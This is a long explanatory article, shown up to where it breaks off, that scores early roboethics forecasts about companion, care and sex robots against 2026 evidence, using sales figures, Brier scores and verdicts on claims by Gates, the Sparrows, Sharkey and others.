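# How Accurate Were Early Robot Ethics Predictions About Companion, Care and Sex Robots?

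## What did early robot ethics predict, and how can a warning be checked?

Roboethics, or robot ethics, is the study of the moral questions that arise when people design, sell and use robots. The name dates from the early 2000s. From roughly 2005 to 2016, philosophers, engineers, futurists and campaigners wrote a great deal about machines that would keep people company, look after the old and the young, and serve as sexual partners. Some of these writers named a year by which the machines would be in ordinary use. Many more described what would go wrong if people used them. Most of the named years have passed, so anyone can now compare the claims with the world at the end of 2026. A fair comparison has to distinguish dated forecasts from conditional warnings, because they can fail in quite different ways.

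### The machines

Researchers are often reluctant to define the word "robot". According to Nyholm (2023), in *Social Robots and Society*, those who do usually mean an embodied machine that senses its surroundings and responds through actuators (motors, wheels, grippers) to perform a task. A social robot is a physical machine whose makers intend it to interact with people through speech, gesture, expression or touch. A Roomba vacuum cleaner is a robot by the first definition but not a social robot, because nobody designed it to interact with people.

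A companion robot is a social robot meant to keep someone company over time. Examples are Paro, which looks like a baby seal and reacts to the person holding it, and Sony's robot dog Aibo. A care robot helps to look after old, ill or disabled people and need not be sociable. *A Literature Review on New Robotics* (Royakkers and van Est, 2015) describes two. RIBA II, a Japanese machine, helps carers to lift people. Kompai, from the French company Robosoft, has wheels but no arms, follows spoken commands and connects a resident to a doctor by video. A sex robot is a full-body humanoid for sexual use that, unlike a sex doll, has sensors or can move or hold a conversation.

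Verdicts on the predictions depend on these borders. Scholars have not agreed on where a doll ends and a robot begins, according to *A methodological reckoning for the empirical study*, and companies' mixed product lines make classification harder. Realbotix took over the maker of RealDoll, the best-known American sex doll, in 2024, and also sells humanoids to hotels and casinos. Its chief executive told The Robot Report that those humanoids "are not capable of physical intimacy", so it would be wrong to count them as sex robots because of the company's history.

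The other distinction is between robots and software. A companion chatbot is a program without a body that people talk to by text or voice for friendship, romance or emotional support. Nyholm treats chatbots as examples of "social robots or bots", but it is safer to keep robots and chatbots separate when checking predictions. Otherwise, a phone app could count as fulfilling a prediction that every home would have a robot friend.

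### How roboethics began

Gianmarco Veruggio, an Italian roboticist who ran the Scuola di Robotica in Genoa, coined the word "roboethics" in 2002 and introduced it publicly at a symposium in Sanremo in January 2004. Veruggio and Operto (2010), in *Ethical and societal guidelines for Robotics*, recall that the two-day meeting took place in the study of Villa Nobel, when the word was in no encyclopedia and a Google search could not find it. Veruggio (2005), in *The Birth of Roboethics*, lists the organisers as his school, a robotics laboratory in Pisa and a theological institute in Rome. They invited philosophers, lawyers, sociologists and moralists to meet with robot scientists. Daniela Cerqui, an anthropologist, observed three attitudes among the participants. Some thought their work was purely technical and felt no social responsibility for it. Others cared about near-term conduct, such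 as whether a robot treats elderly people with respect, and a few wanted to discuss the gap between rich and poor countries.

Veruggio wanted robotics to address ethics early. Nuclear physics and genetic engineering, he wrote, had considered ethics only under the pressure of "dramatic and troubling events", and robotics should not wait for such events. Philosophers call this kind of work anticipatory ethics, which means assessing a technology morally before it is in wide use, based on expectations about its future. Because the effects have not yet happened, the assessment can only be as good as those expectations.

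Institutions took up the idea quickly. In February 2004, participants at a robot fair in Fukuoka, Japan, signed a declaration that next-generation robots "will be partners that coexist with human beings". The engineers' association IEEE set up a committee on the subject the same year. EURON, a European network of robotics researchers, then paid for a workshop to map the whole field. Veruggio announced it for Rome in October 2005, but it met in Genoa at the end of February 2006.

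The result was Veruggio's *EURON Roboethics Roadmap* (2006), which drew on more than fifty contributors and covers only about ten years ahead. It sets aside robot consciousness, free will and robot rights as premature, and focuses on the conduct of designers, manufacturers and users, leaving the morals of the machines for later. Veruggio and Operto's *Roboethics* (2006) has the same emphasis, describing roboethics as the ethics "inspiring the design, development and employment of Intelligent Machines".

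Industrial, military and surgical robots take up much of the roadmap. The parts that concern companionship, care and sex are short, and they consist mostly of lists:

| Robot | What the contributors hoped for | What they feared |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids in homes, hospitals and schools | An active old age without being a burden on others | Attachment problems, "disorganization in children", confusion between real and artificial, lost jobs |
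| Babysitters and assistants to the elderly | Better quality of life, more safety | Addiction, loss of privacy, unclear liability |
| Robot toys such as Aibo | A "friend" or "brother" for only children, help for autistic children | Loss of touch with the real world, addiction |
| Sexual robots | Less sexual exploitation of women and children | Problems of intimacy and attachment |

The roadmap gives sales figures for only one of these machines, Aibo, of which Sony had sold over 150,000 since 1999 at upwards of $2,000 each. It describes robot babysitters in the present tense, as "patient, talkative, able to play many games", as if they were already in use. The contributors stated that they had tried to analyse the current situation "rather than the imaginable", but they also admitted that robotics had not yet produced any practical ethical cases. Without cases, they relied mostly on imagination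 for babysitters and sexual robots. When news came that the South Korean government was drafting an ethical charter for robots, Veruggio welcomed it, but he added in *Model behaviour* that roboethics was still "identifying the real questions".

Besides robot builders, the writers included academics, futurists and campaigners. Ethicists such as Robert and Linda Sparrow and Noel and Amanda Sharkey wrote about care homes and nurseries, and the sociologist Sherry Turkle wrote about loneliness. Among the futurists, David Levy argued that sex robots might help to end sex trafficking, and Ian Yeoman expected robot prostitutes. The campaigners came last, with the anthropologist Kathleen Richardson launching the Campaign Against Sex Robots in 2015. These writers disagreed about most things, but they all expected the robots to arrive. Builders looking for funds and campaigners looking for support both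 have reason to say that a machine is coming soon.

### Four kinds of claim

An adoption forecast is a claim about how many people or institutions will use a technology, and by when. Royakkers and van Est attribute one to Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, "a robot in every home by 2015", which they thought highly unlikely. In the one sentence of his that they quote, Gates speaks only of perhaps being on the verge of a new era and gives no date, so the forecast may have become more specific in the retelling.

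A conditional warning has the form "if this technology is widely used, this harm will follow". Turkle, for example, feared that people who grew used to undemanding robot companions would lose their social skills and become lonelier. Her warning could be true even if nobody ever bought a companion robot, because it isn't a prediction about sales. Sparrow and Sparrow's 2006 warning that robots in elder care would leave old people with less human contact has the same form.

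Other claims concern a psychological mechanism in how people react to a certain kind of machine. Most of the early literature relied on anthropomorphism, the tendency to attribute human qualities to things that are not human. Royakkers and van Est cite research in which young children became much more attached to toy robots than to dolls or teddy bears. Researchers can test such a claim with a few robots and a group of children, without waiting for a market to develop, so it may hold up well even if every adoption forecast around it fails. But it establishes less than people tend to think, because a child's attachment to a robot does not show that the robot has harmed the child.

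The last kind is the moral judgement. Sparrow and Sparrow hold, in Nyholm's summary, that a relationship can be meaningful only between beings capable of reciprocal affect and concern. If ten thousand owners of robot seals reported that they were delighted, Sparrow and Sparrow could reply that the owners still didn't have a meaningful relationship with the robots. No event can confirm or refute a judgement like this, though philosophers can argue against it, and some do.

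A single warning often mixes these kinds of claim, so one has to separate them before checking anything. Robert Sparrow warned that imitation carries the ethical danger that people will mistake their creations for what they are not. This is partly a claim about a mechanism, and an experiment can show whether people do make that mistake. But it is a judgement whether the mistake is morally wrong if it calms a frightened old woman.

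Whether a prediction can be checked also depends on its verb. The roadmap's statement that robots "will be used as sexual partners in many fields, from therapy to prostitution" is a forecast, though a loose one. Its statement that sexual robots "could decrease" sexual exploitation is hardly a claim, because they could have had that effect even if they did not. Such hedges also protect sceptics from being proved wrong. Royakkers and van Est wrote in 2015 that care robots "may not widely enter" the field of care in the next ten years, a statement that, read strictly, no outcome could have disproved.

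### Choosing the claims and naming the verdicts

Any field can look foolish if you quote only its worst sentences. In August 2014, the Pew Research Center published *AI, Robotics, and the Future of Jobs*, a long collection of expert opinions, almost all about employment. Much of the press attention went to jobs and to "sexbots", and Robohub's *Finally somebody debunks the Pew Research Center's...* (2014) pointed out that Pew's experts had barely mentioned sexbots. A collection of failed predictions drawn from the headlines would consist almost entirely of claims about sex robots.

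A better rule is to start from the works that later writers cite most and judge every dated or testable claim in them, including the dull ones and the ones that came true. The list should also include sceptics' forecasts. For example, Royakkers and van Est expected that the social robots then on sale would probably remain fads and gadgets for another ten years, so that claim can be checked in 2025.

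The rule has its own bias, because writers may cite a work for being striking or for later looking prescient, and citation counts favour academics who publish in English. Still, it stops whoever judges the claims from choosing them by their outcome, which would be the worst bias.

Each claim then receives one of six verdicts, on the evidence available at the end of 2026.

| Verdict | When a claim earns it |
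|---|---|
| Borne out | What the author described happened, and by the date, if there was one |
| Wrong | The date passed, or the condition came about, and the thing did not happen |
| Untested | The claim depended on an "if", and the "if" never came true |
| Borne out in another technology | The effect arrived, but through something other than the robot the author had in mind |
| Undecided for lack of data | The condition came about, but nobody has measured the result well enough |
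| Not yet due | The date lies beyond 2026 |

"Untested" is the verdict most open to abuse, because it can excuse a writer from blame for a wrong forecast. If someone warns about robot nannies for ten years and no robot nannies appear, the warning itself earns neither credit nor blame. But warnings often include a forecast of adoption. The roadmap stated that "in a few years we are going to cohabit" with robots that have self-knowledge and autonomy, in an engineer's sense of those words. That forecast can be wrong about timing even if every warning that depends on it is untested, so the forecast and the warnings need separate verdicts.

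Many conditional warnings concern what happens to one person or on one ward, so a trial in a few care homes can test them before robots are widely adopted. Only the warnings about society at large, such as a general loss of social skills, can't be tested until the robots are in wide use.

The verdict "borne out in another technology" can be misused in a different way, because almost any gloomy remark about machines will fit some later machine. The verdict is meaningful only if the later harm came about in the way the author described, through the same weakness in people or the same conduct by companies.

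### A worked example: "a commonplace" by 2025

Between November 2013 and January 2014, Pew and Elon University invited more than 12,000 experts and interested members of the public to answer questions online about the future of the internet. Nearly 1,900 answered a question about robots, AI and jobs. Pew warned that the answers represent only the respondents, who had chosen to take part. A bonus question asked how far AI and robotics would be part of the "ordinary landscape of the general population by 2025".

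Stowe Boyd, lead researcher at the technology analysis firm GigaOM Research, replied that teenagers would no longer deliver pizzas, robotic vehicles would tend small urban farms, and AIs would read X-rays, with humans called in only when the machines disagreed. He also wrote a line that was widely repeated, "Robotic sex partners will be a commonplace", and added that they would be a source of scorn and division, much as selfies were in 2014. His answer contains at least five claims, and the one about X-rays could be right even if those about sex robots are wrong. Only the claims about sex robots matter here.

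The claim is an adoption forecast with a date but no number, and "commonplace" could mean almost anything. A strict reader might require most households to own one, since Boyd's comparison was with the selfie. A lenient reader might only require most people to have heard of them, which was already true when he made the forecast. Either reading decides the verdict before any evidence is examined. This can be avoided by setting a threshold that favours the forecaster, then checking whether the verdict changes when the threshold moves.

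Here, "commonplace" means that by the end of 2025, in at least one large rich country, one adult in twenty had used a sex robot at least once. This threshold is generous, since nobody would call a car or a dishwasher commonplace at 5%. But at that level most people would probably know somebody who had tried a sex robot, which seems a fair minimum for calling them commonplace.

The best single figure comes from a large German survey, reported in *Do People Dream of Sex with Androids?*, in which 3.9% of participants said they had used a sex doll or a sex robot. Because that figure includes dolls, the share who had used a robot can be no higher and is probably far lower, so the claim does not meet the threshold.

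Boyd's prediction would fail even if the threshold were much lower, at one per cent of American adults. In June 2026, after Boyd's deadline, Business Insider's *We Were Promised Sex Robots by 2026. Where Are They?* (2026) reported that a Chinese manufacturer with 160 employees sold about 21 AI dolls a month, most of them to Americans. One per cent of American adults is more than two and a half million people, and supplying each of them with a robot within a year would take about ten thousand manufacturers selling at that rate. Sharing or renting robots would reduce that number, but not by enough to matter.

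Boyd's prediction could count as correct if sex dolls counted as robots. *Design, Use, and Effects of Sex Dolls and Sex Robots*, a 2020 scoping review, mentions a 2016 German web survey in which 9% of men and 2% of women said they had used a sex doll. Half of the 2,000 people in the sample were women, so the average is 5.5%. If dolls count, that figure alone puts "robotic sex partners" over the 5% line, nine years early. The two German surveys do not agree well even about dolls, so either number should be treated with some care. Boyd also wrote "robotic", and dolls have no sensors, movement or conversation. The definition of the object can decide a verdict as easily as the threshold can.

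The forecast was wrong. The remark about scorn and division is untested, because it described how people would react once the robots were common, and they never became common. There was plenty of scorn a year later even so.

Boyd's line tells us little about roboethics. He was a technology analyst answering a bonus question, and the selection rule above would exclude his answer. It serves as an illustration because it is short, dated and easy to check.

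### Was the mistake visible at the time?

The forecast looks silly in 2026, but that reaction deserves some suspicion because of hindsight bias, the tendency to believe, once we know how something turned out, that we could have seen it coming. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff demonstrated this bias in 1975. He gave people an account of an obscure nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas and told some of them how it had ended. Those who knew the ending rated it as more likely than the others did, even when he asked them to answer as if they did not know. Anyone who judges old predictions also knows what happened, and may be biased in the same way.

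The best protection is to read the reasons of people who objected before the outcome was known. Within weeks of Boyd's answer, Erik Sofge, a reporter for the magazine Popular Science, quoted it in full and treated it as the prime example of science fiction posing as forecasting. In *Sex Bots, Robo-Maids, and Other Sci-Fi Myths of the Coming Robot Economy* (2014), he conceded that the line might be only "a long, meandering walk to a punchline about selfies", but he took it seriously and checked it against the products. Roxxxy, a talking humanoid that had appeared at a trade show in 2010, was not on sale. Abyss Creations, the maker of RealDoll, had started adding sensors and motors to its dolls but had given up. A plain RealDoll with no machinery already cost $5,000 or more. Getting from there to something as widespread as the selfie in eleven years would take several breakthroughs in cost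 alone, and investors willing to pay for them.

Anyone could have checked these facts in 2014, so the forecast's failure was foreseeable. Sofge also explained the failure more generally, arguing that people who know technology but do not build robots tend to leave out manufacturing costs, regulation and the slow replacement of old equipment, so the machines always seem to be about a decade away. He added that hardly anyone reviews bad predictions afterwards. A year later, Woudhuysen (2015) was blunter, writing in *Invasion of the sexbots?* that "the sexbots are not coming."

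Critics can also mislead if they are chosen because they were right. Christopher Wilkinson, a retired European Union official, told Pew that AI and robotics would remain a niche and leave the vast majority of people untouched for the foreseeable future. His forecast held up for sex robots but not for AI. Business Insider cites a finding by the non-profit Common Sense Media that 72% of teenagers have tried an AI companion. Since someone who doubts every technology will be right about the ones that fail, Sofge's objection carries more weight than Wilkinson's because Sofge gave reasons that applied to this product and this deadline.

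### Scoring a probability

"Right" and "wrong" are crude marks for a forecast, since they treat a confident mistake and a hesitant one alike. Where forecasters state a probability, the usual remedy is the Brier score, after the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who proposed it in 1950. In its simplest form it is the squared difference between the probability p that the forecaster gave and the outcome o, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

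Brier score = (p − o)²

A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. Sex robots did not become commonplace by 2025, so o = 0. Someone who had given Boyd's claim a 90% chance would score 0.9² = 0.81, compared with 0.25 for a 50% chance and 0.01 for a 10% chance. Boyd gave no number, but if "will be" means certainty, his score is 1.

Squaring the error gives forecasters a reason to report the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 30% chance. If she reports p, her expected score is 0.3 × (1 − p)² + 0.7 × p², which is lowest, at 0.21, when p is 0.3. Reporting 10% to sound decisive or 50% to play safe would worsen her expected score to 0.25.

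A single forecast still proves little. Someone who gives a 90% probability to each of ten events, nine of which happen, has a very good average score of 0.09, even though the one miss scores a poor 0.81. Judging a forecaster therefore takes many forecasts with numbers attached, which the early robot ethicists rarely supplied. The roadmap's lists of benefits and problems contain no probabilities. Where the ethicists wrote only "will", "could" or "may", we have to rely on the six verdicts, which are a coarser tool.

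### A sound warning about an unlikely harm

Probabilities also clear up a confusion that runs through the whole debate about these robots. Imagine an ethicist in 2010 who thinks it very likely, say 80%, that a certain robot would do harm if people used it widely. Imagine that the chance of wide use is 10%. The chance that the robot spreads and does the harm is then

0.10 × 0.80 = 0.08

or 8%. The ethicist is right that the robot is dangerous. A neighbour who expects no such harm is also right, with 92% confidence. They are not disagreeing, although in a newspaper they would certainly appear to be. The trouble starts when a reader hears the 80% and takes it for the chance that the harm will happen, which is ten times too high.

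Suppose the robot never catches on. No harm follows, as the 8% figure made likely. But this doesn't test the 80% figure, which applied only if the robot caught on, so the absence of victims shows neither that the ethicist was right about the robot nor that she was wrong. A critic can still fairly ask whether she told her readers that the robot had a 10% chance of catching on.

This calculation omits the possibility that the same harm might happen without the robots. The full chance of harm is the chance of adoption times the chance of harm given adoption, plus the chance of no adoption times the chance of harm without it. If the robots were not adopted and some other product had a 5% chance of doing the same damage, that would add 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.045, raising the total from 8% to 12.5%. A writer who thinks only about the robot will miss the second term, even if she understands its potential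 users well.

Whether an 8% chance of harm is worth acting on depends on how bad the harm would be and how burdensome the precaution is. Much of what Veruggio and the roadmap's contributors asked for in 2006 would have imposed little burden. They wanted psychologists to monitor the effects of robot toys on children, and they saw a need to monitor the mental health of lonely people in the care of machines. A small chance of serious harm is enough to justify such monitoring, but it is a much weaker reason for banning the machines.

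## Did companion and household robots spread as fast as expected?

Household robots spread widely between 2006 and 2026, at times selling faster than the industry had projected, but almost all of them clean floors. Companion robots have found only small markets, and robots that lift, wash or feed people are even rarer. How accurate a forecast looks therefore depends largely on which robots the forecaster had in mind.

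### Bill Gates and the year 2015

In *A Robot in Every Home*, Bill Gates (2007) gave no year by which robots would become common. The forecast "a robot in every home by 2015", which Royakkers and van Est attribute to him, adds the date to his title. Gates compared robotics with the personal computer business of the mid-1970s, when hobbyists were still working out what the machines were for. He could imagine robots becoming "a nearly ubiquitous part of our day-to-day lives", and he thought it quite likely that they would give old people physical help and even companionship. But he warned in his opening paragraph that nobody could say when the industry would take off, or even whether it would.

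The dates in Gates's article all come from other people. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's trade body, expected owners to install seven million more personal robots by 2008, beyond the two million in use in 2004. A South Korean ministry hoped to see a robot in every home in the country by 2013. The Japanese Robot Association predicted that the personal robot industry would be worth more than $50 billion a year by 2025. Someone who remembered the article's title and one of these dates could easily have combined them.

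Gates discussed the subject again a year later in an interview published as Scientific American's *CES Special* (2008). He stood by the article but said he had been clear that "it wasn't going to be an overnight thing". He said no single use yet made everybody want a robot, except perhaps the Roomba, "a tiny bit", and that cleaning a whole apartment was "really a tough problem". He also pointed out that more than thirty years had passed between the first personal computers and people routinely watching video on them. On that timetable, robots would reach a similar stage in the late 2030s, though Gates did not draw that conclusion himself.

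The 2015 forecast failed, but it is poor evidence about Gates's judgement. He did predict that most robots would be specialised devices that looked nothing like the humanoid C-3PO from Star Wars, and he was right.

### South Korea's deadlines

The South Korean Ministry of Information and Communication made a much bolder prediction. According to Onishi (2006), in *In a Wired South Korea, Robots Will Feel Right at Home*, it expected a robot in every household between 2015 and 2020. The government had brought broadband to 72% of households in about five years and meant to do something similar with robots. It had recruited more than 30 companies and 1,000 scientists, and networked robots that taught children English and passed messages to parents were due to enter mass production by 2007.

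Three months later, UPI's *Robots to do household work in S. Korea* (2006) gave 2020 as the target date and described a trial planned for that autumn in 1,000 households and 40 kindergartens. Five kinds of wheeled robot, priced between $1,000 and $2,000, were to clean, read to children, look after pets and identify visitors. Most of the computing would happen over the internet, which would keep the machines cheap. Press reports less than a year apart gave three different deadlines for the ministry's goal, including the 2013 date that Gates reported.

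All three dates have passed, and the target was out of reach even by the latest. South Korea had about 21 million households in 2020. Buyers worldwide bought almost 18.5 million robots for domestic tasks that year, as Robohub reported from IFR's figures, so giving every Korean household one would have taken more than a year's world supply. Nearly all of those robots were floor cleaners, which cannot read to a child. Broadband was a poor precedent because families already knew what they wanted the internet for, while nobody had found an equivalent use for a robot. Gates described this difficulty in his interview.

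### What were Sharkey's millions?

Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist at the University of Sheffield, brought industry projections into the ethical debate. In *The Ethical Frontiers of Robotics*, published in *Science*, Sharkey (2008) cited International Federation of Robotics (IFR) figures projecting that sales of service robots would total about 5.5 million in 2008 and 11.5 million by 2011. He wrote that service robots were "set to enter our lives in unprecedented numbers" and discussed machines that mind children and look after older people.

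The projection was right, if the two numbers are running totals, which is the natural way to read them. By the end of 2008, according to IFR's *World Robotics 2009* (2009), buyers had taken about 4.4 million household robots and 2.8 million entertainment robots, or 7.2 million together. Tobe (2012), in *2011 industrial and service robotics statistics*, gives sales of 2.5 million personal and domestic robots for 2011, up 15% on the year before, which implies about 2.2 million in 2010. Adding these gives

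7.2 + 2.2 + 2.5 = 11.9 million

even if nobody had bought a single robot in 2009.

The sum needs some caution, because IFR bases its service robot figures on samples and strongly discourages comparing one year's report with another's. Its forecasts have also missed in both directions, though not badly for a young industry. The one Gates quoted implied nine million personal robots by 2008, but buyers had taken 7.2 million. The charts in IFR's *World Robotics 2008* (2008) put the total at about 7.2 million by 2010, a level the market reached two years early.

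The household robots people bought were mainly vacuum cleaners and lawnmowers. The entertainment robots included toys, hobby kits and machines for teaching, and IFR described most of them as "very low cost". Tobe's figures give an average price of about $250 for 2011 ($636 million divided by 2.5 million robots). Very few of these machines can have been similar to an Aibo, which had cost upwards of $2,000.

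Sharkey's own examples were quite different: PaPeRo, a child-minding robot that NEC was testing in Japan; My Spoon, which feeds people who cannot feed themselves; and a Sanyo bathtub that washes its occupant. IFR described the market for robots that help disabled people as still small. Sharkey listed cleaning and domestic work among the uses of the 11.5 million robots, and did not say that they would be nannies and carers. Still, a reader who saw that number and then read about robot nannies a few paragraphs later could easily have connected the two.

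The industry also misjudged the mix of robots. The IFR forecast sales of 4.8 million household robots and 6.8 million entertainment robots for 2009 to 2012, an average of 1.2 million and 1.7 million a year. Computer & Automation's *Results of the study World Robotics 2012 Service Robots* gives 1.7 million robots for private use and 841,000 entertainment robots for 2011. (It presents the second figure as part of the first, but Tobe's 2.5 million is the sum of the two.) Household robots therefore sold well above the forecast average and entertainment robots at about half of it. These errors offset each other, so the total looked about right.

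The Japanese forecast of $50 billion a year is harder to judge. IFR's *Executive Summary World Robotics 2019 Service Robots* (2019) values the world's personal and domestic robot sales at $3.66 billion for 2018, far below the forecast. But the Japanese association must have been measuring something broader, because it put the industry at $5 billion a year when Gates was writing, about eight times what IFR counted in 2011. The association predicted tenfold growth, and IFR's narrower market had already grown nearly sixfold between 2011 and 2018. The forecast's accuracy can't be settled without the association's definition of the industry.

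In 2010 Martin Hägele, who chaired IFR's service robot group, was far more cautious than the Korean ministry, even though he represented the companies that hoped to sell robot companions and butlers. These robots would fetch drinks, pick things up off the floor and heat food. *Service Robots* (Robotic Industries Association, 2010) reports that he called them a long-term project that might not mature fully before 2020. He cited the technical progress still needed, the difficulty of making them cheaply, and the fact that people arrange their homes for their own comfort and not for robots.

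### The vacuum cleaner that sceptics underrated

Royakkers and van Est were right to doubt the 2015 date, but they also thought households were unlikely to start using simple cleaning robots "in droves". They argued, reasonably, that a robot vacuum does only part of one chore and that its owner has to adapt to it. In one study they cite, almost all users had rearranged their homes for the robot by hiding cables, moving furniture or removing deep carpets. They added that research on the history of technology shows people quickly lose interest in devices that require too many changes to their habits.

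People bought the robots anyway. The figures below all originate with IFR. Robohub reported those for 2014 (in *IFR predicts double digit growth for service robots through 2018*) and 2020. The 2024 figure is from IFR's *Service robots see global growth boom*.

| Year | Sales worldwide | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2008 | 940,000 | Robot vacuum cleaners |
| 2014 | 4.7 million | All personal and domestic robots |
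| 2018 | 11.6 million | Robot vacuums and floor cleaners |
| 2020 | 17.2 million | Robots for cleaning indoor floors |
| 2024 | Close to 20 million | All consumer robots, mostly for domestic tasks |

The rows do not all count the same thing, and IFR's warning about comparing reports applies here too. But sales of floor cleaners rose about eighteenfold between 2008 and 2020, far more than a change of sample could explain. Growth has continued since, and LiveNews.co.nz's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* (2026), which carries IFR's latest announcement, reports that consumer robot sales rose 37% in 2025.

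Royakkers and van Est were wrong, but by somewhat less than the table suggests, because they wrote about Europe and the United States and the worldwide totals include Asian buyers. They described the inconvenience correctly but overestimated how much people would mind it. The average floor-cleaning robot cost about $140 by 2020, based on the total value IFR gave, and many people will put up with moving a few cables at that price.

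### Why the doubts about physical care held up

Robert and Linda Sparrow, usually remembered for their moral objections to robots in elder care, also doubted that the most useful of these robots would arrive soon. Sparrow and Sparrow (2006, *In the hands of machines?*) judged it "exceedingly unlikely" that robots would, in the near to medium future, play any significant part in fetching and carrying for older people, steadying them as they walked, bathing them, or lifting or turning them in bed.

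Sparrow and Sparrow started from what the task required rather than from the latest prototype. A robot strong enough to lift a person is heavy and could crush somebody if it fell, a danger that led factories to keep their robots away from people. The robot would also have to be waterproof for bathing, and dependable, since one that broke down halfway through would be worse than no help. They then asked what else could do the job, and noted that walking frames, powered wheelchairs and mechanical hoists already existed and would go on improving. Many forecasters leave out this question, although a new machine has to outperform future alternatives as well as present ones.

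The judgement has held for twenty years, which is long enough to count as the medium term. Some Japanese nursing homes do use robotic lifting aids, but physical care has not become a major use of robots. According to LiveNews.co.nz, companies shipped almost 250,000 professional service robots in 2025. Transport and logistics was the largest category, with 117,500 robots, followed by hospitality and then cleaning.

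Sparrow and Sparrow were more hopeful about cleaning, where the movements are simpler and the surroundings more regular. They thought it possible that robots would become good enough at it within two decades, but declined to say whether it was likely. Robots did become good enough at cleaning floors in that time. Sparrow and Sparrow were sceptical only about certain tasks, and they told readers that some of what they warned against would probably not happen soon. Few of the other ethicists separated the danger of a machine so carefully from the chance that anyone would use it.

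### Companion robots, counted one by one

Royakkers and van Est expected social robots to remain fads, and a more recent paper, *Robots are Increasingly* (Gamboa, 2025), supports that prediction. Gamboa, a design researcher at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, writes that social robots are "increasingly decommissioned, discontinued, or unfunded". The research literature gives the opposite impression. Gamboa assembled a poem from the opening sentences of papers in the digital library of the Association for Computing Machinery, which repeatedly describe robots as "increasingly" present in homes, streets and daily life.

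Gamboa picked sentences that fitted her poem, so it shows that the habit exists but not how common it is. Her explanation is still plausible. Saying that robots are everywhere gives researchers a ready reason to study them, and a rise in the number of papers can be mistaken for a rise in the number of robots. Gamboa admits that she has used the phrase herself, about drones. The phrase is true of robots in general, as she acknowledges and as sales of robot vacuum cleaners show, but mostly false of sociable robots.

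Sony had sold more than 150,000 of its first Aibo robot dogs by the time of Veruggio's roadmap, but it discontinued them in 2006 after poor sales and a restructuring. It released a new version in 2018 and sold about 20,000 in Japan in the first six months. The new Aibo cost about $2,900 in the United States. Gamboa calls it fairly successful but "far from ubiquitous".

Pepper, a child-sized humanoid from the Japanese company SoftBank, got the most publicity and probably did worst. SoftBank stopped making it in 2020, after about 27,000 units. Gamboa cites a Reuters report that Pepper had lost money from the beginning. Paro is still in production, but at about $6,000 in the United States it has sold mainly to institutions. Lovot, a soft robot on wheels designed only to be cuddled, went on sale in Japan in 2019 for about 300,000 yen (then a little under $3,000) plus a monthly fee.

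Two newer machines, ElliQ and Hyodol, have spread with public agencies doing much of the buying. ElliQ, a talking tabletop device from Intuition Robotics, came out in 2022, and New York State's Office for the Aging ordered more than 800 for older residents. Hyodol is a talking doll that South Korean local governments have given to thousands of old people who live alone. A government worried about lonely pensioners can create demand that the pensioners would not have created themselves, whereas most of the early forecasts imagined a family choosing a robot in a shop.

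These counts come from different years and mix production, sales and orders, so they cannot give an exact total, but the verdict does not depend on one. Even if all six robots together had reached a million homes since 1999, several times what the counts add up to, that would only match about three weeks of floor-cleaning robot sales in 2020.

Other companion robots, including Jibo and Moxie, have disappeared, leaving their owners with machines that depended on the makers' servers. Large companies keep presenting new ones. Gamboa mentions Samsung's Ballie and Amazon's Astro, which Amazon sold by invitation only, and suggests that such robots may serve mainly as publicity. Overall, Royakkers and van Est were right about the market, but "fad" is unfair to Aibo and Paro, which have kept a small and apparently loyal following for two decades, with a long interruption in Aibo's case.

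### Will humanoids change the picture?

Many forecasters were really thinking of a general household servant, a machine people have long expected. Royakkers and van Est recall that in 1964 the engineer Meredith Thring predicted a robot that would do most housework by about 1984, and thought $5 million would be enough to develop it. Almost half a century later, a robot at the University of California, Berkeley took 25 minutes to fold one towel.

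Humanoids are now on sale, in small numbers. LiveNews.co.nz reports that IFR counted about 7,000 full-size humanoids (taller than 140 centimetres) sold in 2025 for commercial and professional work. Most do specialised jobs, and they often need a person to control them remotely. That count excludes home models, but they have had the same limitation. When 1X began taking orders for its $20,000 Neo in October 2025, it planned for remote operators to guide the robot through chores it had not yet learned. A family that buys a humanoid on those terms is partly relying on a human worker, who may be able to see inside the home.

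Even if families had bought all 7,000 humanoids, consumers would still have bought thousands of other robots for each one. IFR lists safety standards, the cost of training and maintenance, and the lack of a strong business case as obstacles. Hägele and the Sparrows described much the same obstacles years ago.

The history of the robot vacuum suggests that slow adoption may not be permanent, because sceptics there mistook the faults of early models for a lasting limit. If humanoid sales doubled every year from 7,000 in 2025, they would pass a million a year in 2033, roughly where robot vacuums stood in 2008. Such growth is not guaranteed. A vacuum that misses a corner does no harm, but a heavy machine that drops a kettle or falls on a child does, so humanoids have to reach a much higher standard before people will trust them at home. The record up to 2026 shows that the promises that gave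 dates were wrong, but it cannot show that the general household robot will never come.

Gates's own forecast has no date, so it doesn't fit the table's scale well, and "not yet due" is the closest verdict. The claim about care robots counts only if its "may not" meant "will not".

| Claim | Verdict |
|---|---|
| A robot in every home by 2015 (attributed to Gates) | Wrong |
| Robots a nearly ubiquitous part of daily life, no date given (Gates) | Not yet due |
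| A robot in every South Korean home by 2013, or by 2020 at the latest (the ministry) | Wrong |
| About 11.5 million service robots by 2011 (IFR, quoted by Sharkey) | Borne out, mostly by vacuum cleaners and toys |
| A personal robot industry worth over $50 billion a year by 2025 (Japanese Robot Association) | Undecided for lack of data |
| Household robot companions not fully mature before 2020 (Hägele) | Borne out |
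| No significant role for robots in physical care in the near to medium term (Sparrow and Sparrow) | Borne out |
| No robot in every home by 2015 (Royakkers and van Est) | Borne out |
| Social robots on sale to remain fads and gadgets for ten years (Royakkers and van Est) | Borne out, apart from a few lasting niche products |
| Care robots not widespread within ten years (Royakkers and van Est) | Borne out |
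| Households unlikely to use simple cleaning robots in droves (Royakkers and van Est) | Wrong |

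## Did care robots reduce older people's contact with other people?

Many ethicists warned that robots would replace care staff and leave old people with less human company. Robots that lift or bathe people are still rare, but by 2017 about a quarter of Japan's nursing homes had a robot of some kind, enough to check the prediction about staffing. Homes with robots employ more people than homes without them. But the researchers did not measure how much time staff spent with residents, so we still don't know whether residents have less human company, which is the part of the warning that matters most to them.

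### How saving labour could cost old people company

Sparrow and Sparrow based their 2006 warning on the finances of Australian care homes. In homes for the frailest residents, staff accounted for 75–80% of operating costs. Managers could raise little more money from subsidies and fees, so they had to control spending. A machine that can do part of a carer's job lets them employ fewer carers.

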